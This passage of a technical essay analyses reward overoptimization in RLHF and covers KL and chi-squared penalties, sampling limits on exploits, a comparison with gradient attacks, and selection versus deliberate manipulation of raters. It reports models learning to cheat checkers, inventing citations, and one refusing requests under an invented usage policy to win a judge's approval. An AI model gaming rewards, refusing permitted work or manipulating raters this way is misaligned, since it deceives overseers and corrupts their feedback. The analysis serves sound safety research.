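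A rare exploit can still get through if the score overrates it enough, and developers may get no warning. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a judge that scores good outputs correctly but scores bad ones $\gamma$ points above them, when they should score one point below. If bad outputs make up 1 in 10,000 and $\gamma$ is 1, the judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.0004. Yet most of the trained model's outputs are bad once $\beta$ falls below about 0.11. Checking typical outputs beforehand would seldom find a bad one. The researchers instead chose outputs for expert labeling from a distribution that gives more weight to what training might produce. On clinical notes and a sycophancy task, correcting the judge with those labels reduced its exploitation, whereas labels on typical outputs did not.

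### Overoptimization measured with a model as the rater

Most of what researchers know about drift and true reward goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a model took the raters' place:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, supplied the "gold" score, which counted as the true reward.
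2. It judged 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgments and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimised a policy against a small reward model and tracked the gold score as the policy drifted.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Its drift has an exact formula. Rank every possible response by score, from $u=0$ for the worst to $u=1$ for the best. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen responses gives

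$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 has thus drifted 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 only 10.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

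where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$, and the whole gain has gone by the time the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the same thing takes about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The team chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, where it predicted the results well. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

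The team attributes most of the decline, and so the constant $b$, to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift.

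Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so we can't tell from the KL how hard a policy has been optimised unless we also know the method. The paper points out that some changes increase KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

The researchers then added a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning runs and varied its strength. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. It also raised the small reward model's score for the same amount of drift, which widened the gap between predicted and true reward, so the team left the penalty out of all its other runs. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

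No person judged any of these responses, so the gap measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. This matters because the large model's scores can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes as a "structural vulnerability", which received a higher gold score of 0.55.

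Gao's team says the main limitation of its work is that it doesn't capture raters' own mistakes, such as approving the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball.

### The same curves in direct alignment methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* is the source of the earlier finding that DPO gets worse at high drift, and it reports the same rise and fall in two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. With loose limits on drift, the largest models did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

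The paper also measured how much of the change in a response's probability could be explained by its length, a feature that policies commonly exploit. Length explained more in small models than in large ones, and more under a tight KL limit than under a loose one. The paper suggests that a policy with little room to change relies more on simple features. Under a tight limit, a policy may therefore learn mostly the raters' crudest preferences, because writing longer answers requires less drift than writing better ones.

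### When extreme scores make drift cheap

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit can fail completely if the score has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the average score is about zero and one response in a million scores above 100. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about a point and drifts only 0.08 nats. If one response in a billion scores above 1,000, giving those 0.1% of the time produces the same gain with a drift of 0.013 nats. The drift needed for the same gain approaches zero as the scores get rarer and higher. The policy still answers almost exactly as before, so the true reward need not improve at all, however high the average score.

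With a light tail, extreme scores are too rare for this to work. If the share of responses scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the share that scores above 100 to 1% takes about 0.94 nats of KL divergence from the starting model, and going further into the tail doesn't much reduce the divergence needed for the same gain. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

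The scores of two public reward models looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have meant about 13 nats of drift from the starting model and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. They could search only a tiny part of the possible text, but the result gives some reason to think that heavy tails are not the main problem in practice.

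But in that case Gao's gold scores should not have fallen. The most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality, and the responses the reward model overrated most were also unusually bad. The paper concludes that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

The heavy-tail problem also applies more to reward models than to people. A rater who chooses between two responses can't give one an arbitrarily high score, and an approval rate can't exceed 100%. So a policy has to fool raters often to gain much from it, which makes the behavior easier to notice.

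### What a KL limit does guarantee

The penalty can still limit how much training increases rater error. Aouad and colleagues proved that the total gain from a drift of $K$ nats is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the same kind of limit applies to rater error alone. If the raters' error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across the reference policy's responses, training can raise the average error by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2K}$.

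Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a similar guarantee for wrong answers without assuming a bell curve. A drift of $K$ nats can change the share of any kind of output by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. With a limit of 0.02 nats, the share of wrong answers can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

So the reply is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the limit loosens. A limit of 0.22 nats permits a change of 33 percentage points, and the shift from "Canberra" to "Sydney" takes only 30. A limit of 2 nats permits a change of 100 points, which rules out nothing. Rater error may rise by 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats and by 4.5 at 10 nats. A limit tight enough to guarantee safety would also prevent most of the improvement that training is meant to produce. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma,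 in which a tight limit holds the policy near the reference policy's level and a loose one lets it exploit mistakes in the reward.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different measure of drift, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so responses that have become thousands of times as likely weigh much more heavily. Let $c$ be the correlation between the score and the true reward across the reference policy's responses. The researchers prove that

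$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\text{gain in score}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. To use this guarantee for correctness, developers have to know how well the score tracks correctness. If they estimate $c$ from the same raters' judgments, the guarantee covers only approval.

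The training objective subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is about 50 for the exploit that grows from 1 in 10,000 responses to half, and 0.75 for the one that grows from 20% to half. The penalty for the rare exploit is thus 67 times the penalty for the common one, compared with about 18 times under KL. Chi-squared therefore restrains rare exploits much more strongly than KL, which already restrains them to some extent, but it still only lightly penalizes an exploit that was already common in the reference policy.

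Laidlaw and colleagues ran an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and unrestricted training reduced the score to 9.16. The score was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment is much better evidence for having some limit than for preferring chi-squared.

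Developers differ on whether to use the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it for tasks that a rule can check, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. The penalty is still common, but not universal, when a reward model supplies the score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out because it brought no improvement. One of the models they trained learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy and then praise its own refusal. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, that model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test.

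Ackermann's team trained small models on school mathematics problems and found that the value of the penalty depended on how easy the reward was to fool. When a weak language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9% without a penalty but reached 55.5% with one. When a rule checked the answers, a smaller policy reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. The first result is evidence against the idea that a penalty is no better than stopping early, unless the policy trained without one also did well at some earlier point. In a similar run without the penalty, the smaller policy's accuracy did peak early, which suggests that both accounts may be partly right.

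A penalty can also preserve the reference policy's faults. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little or no penalty suppressed exploits that an automatic checker accepted. With a stronger penalty, the exploits persisted and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept the policy close to the reference policy's mix of right answers and accepted exploits.

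Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising the size of the gradient instead of the distance from the starting model. They reason that an exploit is often a narrow peak, where a small change to the response would make the score collapse, whereas a good answer stays good when slightly altered. With the weak judge, this raised accuracy to 67.8%. They acknowledge that the method could favour an error that covers a broad, flat region. A preference for longer or more agreeable answers might well be such an error, since small changes to such an answer leave it just as long and agreeable.

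## Where the comparison with gradient attacks breaks down

Unlike an attacker with a perturbation bound, a policy trained with a KL penalty can still change what its answers mean. In most other respects, training on approval is the weaker attack, especially compared with one by an attacker who can calculate gradients.

### An attack through a known network

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. The attacker has white-box access and starts with a single picture, such as the cat. Let $L(x)$ be the classifier's loss, which is high when it gives the correct label a low probability. Each step of the attack is

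$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ then limits each pixel's total change to $\epsilon$. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini points out that developers use the same calculation to train a network, applied to the weights instead of the input, so anyone who can train a model can also attack it.

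Mądry's team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, which suggests that PGD gets near the worst result any gradient-based search would find. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

### Estimating the direction from samples

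Nobody can differentiate a rater's verdict with respect to the words of an answer, so training estimates the gradient by sampling, as black-box attacks do. Ilyas and colleagues put that estimate directly into the formula for projected gradient descent (PGD).

The estimate gets more expensive as the search space grows. The simplest method changes one number at a time and takes two queries for each, or about 300,000 queries per step for a picture with 150,000 pixel values. Attacks of this type needed over 2 million queries on average for standard photographs, according to Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. Random noise patterns are cheaper but less accurate. If the score changes smoothly and the attacker subtracts its starting value, an estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient $g$ from $n$ noise patterns in $D$ dimensions has a relative squared error of

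$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}=\frac{D+1}{n}$$

With 150,000 dimensions and 100 patterns, the squared error of the gradient estimate is 1,500 times the squared length of the gradient. The attack still works because the errors partly cancel over many steps. PGD doesn't rely on this cancellation because it gets the exact gradient from one calculation.

The estimate can be feasible even for a language model with billions of weights, because developers know exactly how each weight affects the probability of each response. Only the score is unknown, so the difficulty depends on how much the responses vary. Longer responses can vary more, and *Judge the Judges* (2019), a study of generated reviews, notes that the variance of the policy gradient grows in proportion to length.

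However, most tokens in a response are nearly certain given the tokens before them. If the policy gives the possible next tokens probabilities $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$, the randomness this choice adds to the estimate is proportional to $1-\sum_i\pi_i^2$. This expression is almost 1 if thousands of tokens are equally likely, 0.5 if two are, and 0 if one is certain. A 500-token response with 50 even choices between two tokens and no other uncertainty therefore adds only a twentieth as much randomness as 500 tokens each chosen evenly from thousands.

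Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that variance was a minor problem in RLHF. A basic policy gradient beat PPO, which has extra steps to keep training stable, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The lack of a derivative makes approval training a weaker attack than PGD, but the gap is much smaller than you would expect from the number of weights.

### What a policy never samples

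A gradient can lead an attacker to inputs that nobody would produce by chance. A policy can only reinforce what it samples. If an exploit has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ responses is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-pn}$$

A deception that depends on six choices in a row, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of about one in a million. An exploit that rare has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. The table compares 100,000 samples with 5 million, roughly the number of responses that Meta's reward models scored in the experiment with hearts.

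| Unlikely choices needed | Probability | Chance in 100,000 samples | Chance in 5 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00001% | 0.0005% |

This calculation assumes that the deception gains no approval until it is complete. If the first choice already increases approval, training makes that choice common, and the second then needs only a 10% chance of appearing. Training can easily find twelve such choices if each one increases approval separately. The sampling limit therefore protects raters best from deceptions that fail unless every part is in place.

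A behavior usually has to succeed more than once during training before a model learns it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so a good player switches tools after the key has failed twice. Reinforcement learning compared several attempts at the same puzzle, and a group of attempts could teach the switch only if at least one of them used the hammer and won. When the researchers expected about 10 such groups over a whole run, the model learned to switch in one run in ten. That rose to half of runs with about 35 expected groups and nine in ten with about 80.

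By that count, an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability would need about 2.2 million groups of 16 responses, or 35 million in total, for an even chance of being learned. This is only a rough guide, because the models had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold varied with the training settings. When the switch was too rare, the key kept winning, so training made the switch rarer, removing between a quarter and a half of its remaining probability. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

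A larger model showed a similar pattern on physics problems where a familiar formula stops applying. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned all 10 mechanisms that it had already got right in more than 10% of samples, but only 6 of the 32 that it had got right in fewer than 0.5%.

Earlier training can remove this protection by making an exploit common enough to sample. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating. After this, most of the larger ones learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated over 96% of the time.

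The sampling limit makes approval training a much weaker attack than PGD. But the exploits a policy samples usually read like ordinary answers, so they may be more likely to fool a person than the strange inputs a gradient attack can find.

### The worst case on one input and the average over many

PGD searches for the worst change to one picture, and the attacker repeats the search for the next. Some attackers instead look for a single pattern that works on many pictures. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a version of PGD that does this by averaging the loss over a batch. The separate searches always do at least as well on average:

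$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x+\delta)\big]$$

Approval training is closer to the right-hand side. A policy can in principle learn a different trick for every prompt, but it tries only a few responses to each, and the same weights have to produce the responses to all of them. Suppose every question has a trick that would get a wrong answer approved 90% of the time, and each trick works on one question in 1,000. PGD could find the right trick each time if raters had gradients. Training would gain more approval from a confident tone that helps slightly on every question.

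The policy is therefore a weaker attacker on any one prompt, but it learns a habit that also works on new prompts. In the puzzle experiment, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules, and 53 learned to switch for all nine. One run never tried the alternative tool for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A policy that learns a general way to impress raters could similarly use it on prompts where it had never sampled the specific exploit.

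Deliberate attacks can show how badly a model might fail. Carlini argues that if someone trying to make a model fail can't do it, chance won't do it either. But a deliberate attack can greatly overestimate how often ordinary training causes failures. Bukharin and colleagues tested a reward model, using a larger one as the judge. Their deliberate attack succeeded on every test prompt, while an ordinary overtrained policy succeeded on 7.6%. Carlini's argument also requires an attacker who searches well. No one has an equivalent of projected gradient descent for human raters, so a failed attempt to fool them is only weak evidence that training won't fool them.

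### Raters who change

A classifier under attack gives the same answer every time it is shown the same picture. People learn, which can make an exploit less effective. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human try to talk people into particular quiz answers, some right and some wrong. Claude was more persuasive overall, but its influence waned over the ten questions, while the humans' did not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who had repeated conversations with an AI assistant and received feedback came to trust it less if it was helpful on some questions and wrong on others.

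Raters can only learn from mistakes they find out about. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested how well people could tell AI-written texts from human ones. Those who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, apparently because they kept using a bad strategy. A rater who never finds out that they approved an invented citation may likewise keep checking citations the same way.

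Rater fatigue could help the policy win with wrong answers. Suppose that alert raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one 45% of the time and tired raters 65% of the time. If half the judgments come from tired raters, the wrong answer wins 55% of comparisons, and training favours it even though alert raters prefer the right one more often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that strain can shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, so averaging across raters won't remove the effect. They propose ways to test for this but haven't measured it.

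Replacing raters removes exploits that depended on particular people, but it also removes whatever those people had learned. Changes in the raters can therefore make training a weaker or a stronger attack, depending mostly on whether the raters discover their mistakes. Raters learn and tire, but between rounds of ratings the policy trains against a reward model, which is as fixed as any classifier.

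### Winning approval by getting better

An attacker can get the label "bus" for a picture of a cat only by making the classifier err. A policy can also win approval by improving its answers. With approval split into quality $q$ and rater error $e$, as before,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[F]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[q]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e]$$

The first term is zero for the altered picture, but it is often the larger of the two for a policy, because approval usually tracks quality. This is probably the most important reason to expect approval training to do less harm than an attack.

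In the quiz experiment, people went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. This gives some idea of how much the truth helps, though part of the gap may come from what people already knew. The truth may also help AI persuaders less than human ones. In a controlled test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, arguing for the truth helped human persuaders, but the effect was only marginal for language models.

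Training experiments offer more direct support. The six models in *Countdown-Code* that did not learn to cheat got better at the actual task, even though cheating would have earned the same reward. But a policy can't earn its reward honestly on questions it can't answer correctly, as in the earlier worked example.

### Attacking the reward model through its gradients

The reward model is a neural network, so developers could differentiate its score and follow the gradient, as they already do with image generators. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) passed the gradient of an aesthetic score back through the steps that produce an image. This raised the score over 200 times faster than reinforcement learning, which they say "discards useful information" when a gradient is available. The images improved at first but eventually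 all looked much alike. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, also warns that training directly on the reward risks overoptimization.

Gradients are harder to use with text because it consists of separate tokens. A small change to the policy's weights changes the odds of writing "Canberra" or "Sydney", but the word already drawn stays the same, so no gradient passes from the score through that word to the weights. One workaround is to give the reward model a blend, such as 60% "Canberra" and 40% "Sydney". *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses such blends and notes that they introduce an error because they differ from any real token. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the gradient to suggest single tokens while a model is writing, and warns that such gradients can be noisy or inconsistent in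 meaning.

Standard RLHF avoids these problems by using only the reward model's score. Developers lose little by this, because reward-model calls take little compute and the variance is manageable. They also don't want to push the score as high as possible, because a faster search would find the reward model's accidental errors sooner.

Even a perfect gradient attack on the reward model would affect the raters only if it transferred to them. When Suya's team tried to make a classifier give photographs a chosen wrong label, attacks transferred at most 0.2% of the time when developed on one surrogate model and 3.4% of the time when developed on several. Gradient-based attacks succeeded nearly every time. A reward model may be a better surrogate because it is fitted to the raters' own choices.

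| | Gradient attack | Training on approval | Training is the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of search | Exact, from the network's derivatives | Estimated from samples and scores | Weaker attacker |
| What it can reach | Inputs nobody would produce by chance | Only what the policy samples, or habits that carry over | Weaker attacker |
| Goal | Worst case on one input | Average over many prompts | Weaker attacker on any one prompt |
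| Result | Usually one altered input | A habit that works on new prompts | Stronger attacker across many prompts |
| Target | Fixed classifier | Raters who learn, tire and leave | Weaker if raters discover mistakes, stronger if they tire |
| Ways to succeed | Only by causing an error | By causing errors or by improving | Weaker attacker while improvement is possible |
| Limit on meaning | True label stays the same | Right answers can become wrong | Stronger attacker |

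## Selection without intent compared with deliberate manipulation

A person who sets out to deceive someone usually has some idea of what the other person believes. Training on approval can produce misleading outputs without any such idea, because each update makes approved outputs more likely whether or not the policy represents the rater at all. But language models learn a lot about people from their training text, and a model could use that knowledge to mislead a rater on purpose.

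Selection and deliberate manipulation can produce exactly the same sentence with an invented citation. Under selection, some of the policy's answers happen to contain invented citations, raters prefer those answers, and training makes such citations more common. Nothing in the model represents the rater. Under deliberate manipulation, the model invents a citation because it predicts that the rater will be impressed and won't look it up.

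### Four criteria for manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise the many definitions of manipulation around four criteria:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to influence them.
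- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

An invented citation that arose by selection can meet every criterion for manipulation except intent. Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including and excluding intent. Researchers don't agree on how to measure it, but if the definition leaves it out, a harmful act that a policy tried once at random could count as manipulation.

Selection typically produces behaviour that falls between chance and a deliberate, systematic pattern. In the earlier example with three rounds of ratings, the final policy invented citations in 28% of its answers, which is too regular to be an accident but involves no plan.

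Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This suggests one way to tell deliberate manipulation from selection without intent. A developer could tell the model, without further training, that the rater will open every citation. A model that invents citations because it expects nobody to check should stop, while one that does so out of a habit selected in training should continue. The test can go wrong if training has already taught the model separate habits for careful and careless raters. Williams and Carroll's policies, for example, treated users differently depending on clues in their notes. The developer would therefore need to describe a kind of check that never came up in training.

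### Deception by an orchid

The early spider orchid, a European wildflower, offers insects no nectar. Its flowers look a little like a female mining bee and give off much the same mix of waxy compounds that attracts males to her. A male tries to mate with the flower and flies off with packets of pollen stuck to his head. He may then carry the pollen to another flower.

The orchid has no brain and no concept of a bee. Its ancestors' flowers varied, and the plants whose flowers attracted more male bees left more offspring. Approval training works in the same way. The policy's outputs vary, raters approve some more than others, and the weights retain the behaviors that earned approval. The replicator equation from the worked example describes both processes. If male bees began to prefer a different scent, existing orchids would keep producing the old one, so they would fail the test for planning.

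Deception can therefore be elaborate and closely fitted to its victim without intent. In a sense the orchid's genes contain detailed information about bees, although the plant never uses it to predict what a bee will do. A policy's weights could contain information about raters in the same way.

We can infer little from the orchid comparison about how quickly a model might learn to manipulate raters. Orchids evolved through an enormous number of insect visits over many generations, while a training run may have fewer than a million ratings. But a language model has already learned from a large body of text about people before those ratings begin, an advantage the orchid's ancestors did not have with bees.

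### Whether a trained model wants approval

*Reward is not the optimization target*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that a model trained on reward doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. In his account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise the trash, approach it and put it away, but doesn't give the robot a goal of receiving reward. By the same logic, approval for invented citations strengthens a model's habit of inventing them, even if getting approval isn't one of the model's goals.

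The discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest examples are algorithms that search ahead for actions with high predicted reward, as a chess program searches for winning moves. PPO doesn't search this way when the model answers a question.

A language model has already learned about reward, graders and reinforcement learning from text before this training starts. Turner has dropped his earlier argument that a system couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have a concept of reward.

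His main argument also does not rule out deliberate manipulation, because it concerns what a model ultimately values. A salesperson can predict exactly what a customer will believe without valuing the customer's approval for its own sake. A model could likewise predict a rater's beliefs to help it finish a task.

### Knowledge in place of queries

Selection can achieve a lot through many small steps. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who helped create the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, describing their training as millions of stacked "micro discoveries". Over 40 days, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for openings that nobody knew. A search guided by results can thus go beyond what people have written down. But AlphaGo Zero had the advantages over RLHF of looking ahead during play and being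 able to play against itself as often as its developers could afford.

A planner can use what it knows from pretraining in place of queries. To see how much this might save, suppose a model considers two possibilities: raters prefer a confident tone 55% of the time, or they prefer a hesitant tone 55% of the time. If it starts with no opinion, the number of comparisons it needs before it gives the truth odds of $o$ to 1 is roughly

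$$n\approx\frac{\ln o}{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

where $p$ is 0.55. The denominator is the average evidence from one comparison, about 0.02. Becoming 90% sure, or 9 to 1, takes about 110 comparisons. A model that is already 90% sure from its reading needs none of these. But a model that is 90% sure of the wrong answer needs about 110 comparisons just to get back to an even chance.

Planning helps most with deceptions that work only when every part is in place. By the earlier calculation, a policy has almost no chance of sampling 12 unlikely choices in a row, but one that plans could work them out together. A planner could also devise an exploit that works only once, such as a wrong step hidden in a single proof.

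A system that plans ahead has more opportunity to manipulate someone over a longer interaction. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system can't get someone addicted in one step but might do so over many. A model has little opportunity to do this with a paid annotator who judges one answer at a time, and more with a user who returns every day.

Unlike deliberate manipulation, selection can find exploits that no one would think to plan, such as the tiny pixel changes that made a photograph seem more catlike to people.

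### The persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a language model. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also checked the accuracy of over 466,000 claims using a language model that could search the web, and the model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

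To test selection, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and this reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing from 12 replies amounts to about 1.6 nats of drift per turn by the best-of-$n$ formula.

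To test deliberate strategies, the researchers instructed the persuading model to use one of several methods from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. In a basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The table gives the main effects in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
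| Reward model picks replies, for open-weight models | +2.32 | 2.22 fewer points of accurate claims |
| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations, for the same models | +0.26, not statistically significant | 4.89 more points of accurate claims |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with the basic prompt | +2.29 | A drop from 78% to 62% accurate claims in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with other prompts |
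| Instruction to fabricate, compared with the instruction to use facts | −0.73, not statistically significant | 2.51 more points of inaccurate claims |

One instruction thus gained about as much as a reward model fitted to more than 56,000 conversations. This fits the idea that a model's existing knowledge can replace queries. But it took large experiments to find that the instruction to use facts was the best of eight prompts. The next best gained 1.37 points over the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a style of sympathetic conversation, had support in earlier research but did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. A planner relying on that research might have chosen one of them.

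Knowing more about the individual helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. If the same were true of raters, a planner would get most of its benefit from general knowledge about people, which it could use on any rater.

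Additional factual claims seem to explain only part of the reward model's effect on persuasion. Across the different prompts, conversations were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional claim. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. If the same rate applied, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect, and the rest would come from features that the researchers had not named. However, the researchers attribute 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions to the number of claims.

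On commercial models, the reward model gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from.

### Inaccuracy without an intention to mislead

Most of these changes made the models less accurate, although only one instruction asked for false information. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive options would produce 15.9 points of persuasion, compared with 9.4 in an average condition, and that 29.7% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

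The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. The instruction to fabricate did not measurably increase persuasion, and conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product of including more information. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether skilful lies would persuade people.

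Counting inaccurate claims also misses manipulation that relies on the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real crashes. A conversation containing only such claims would get a perfect score for accuracy.

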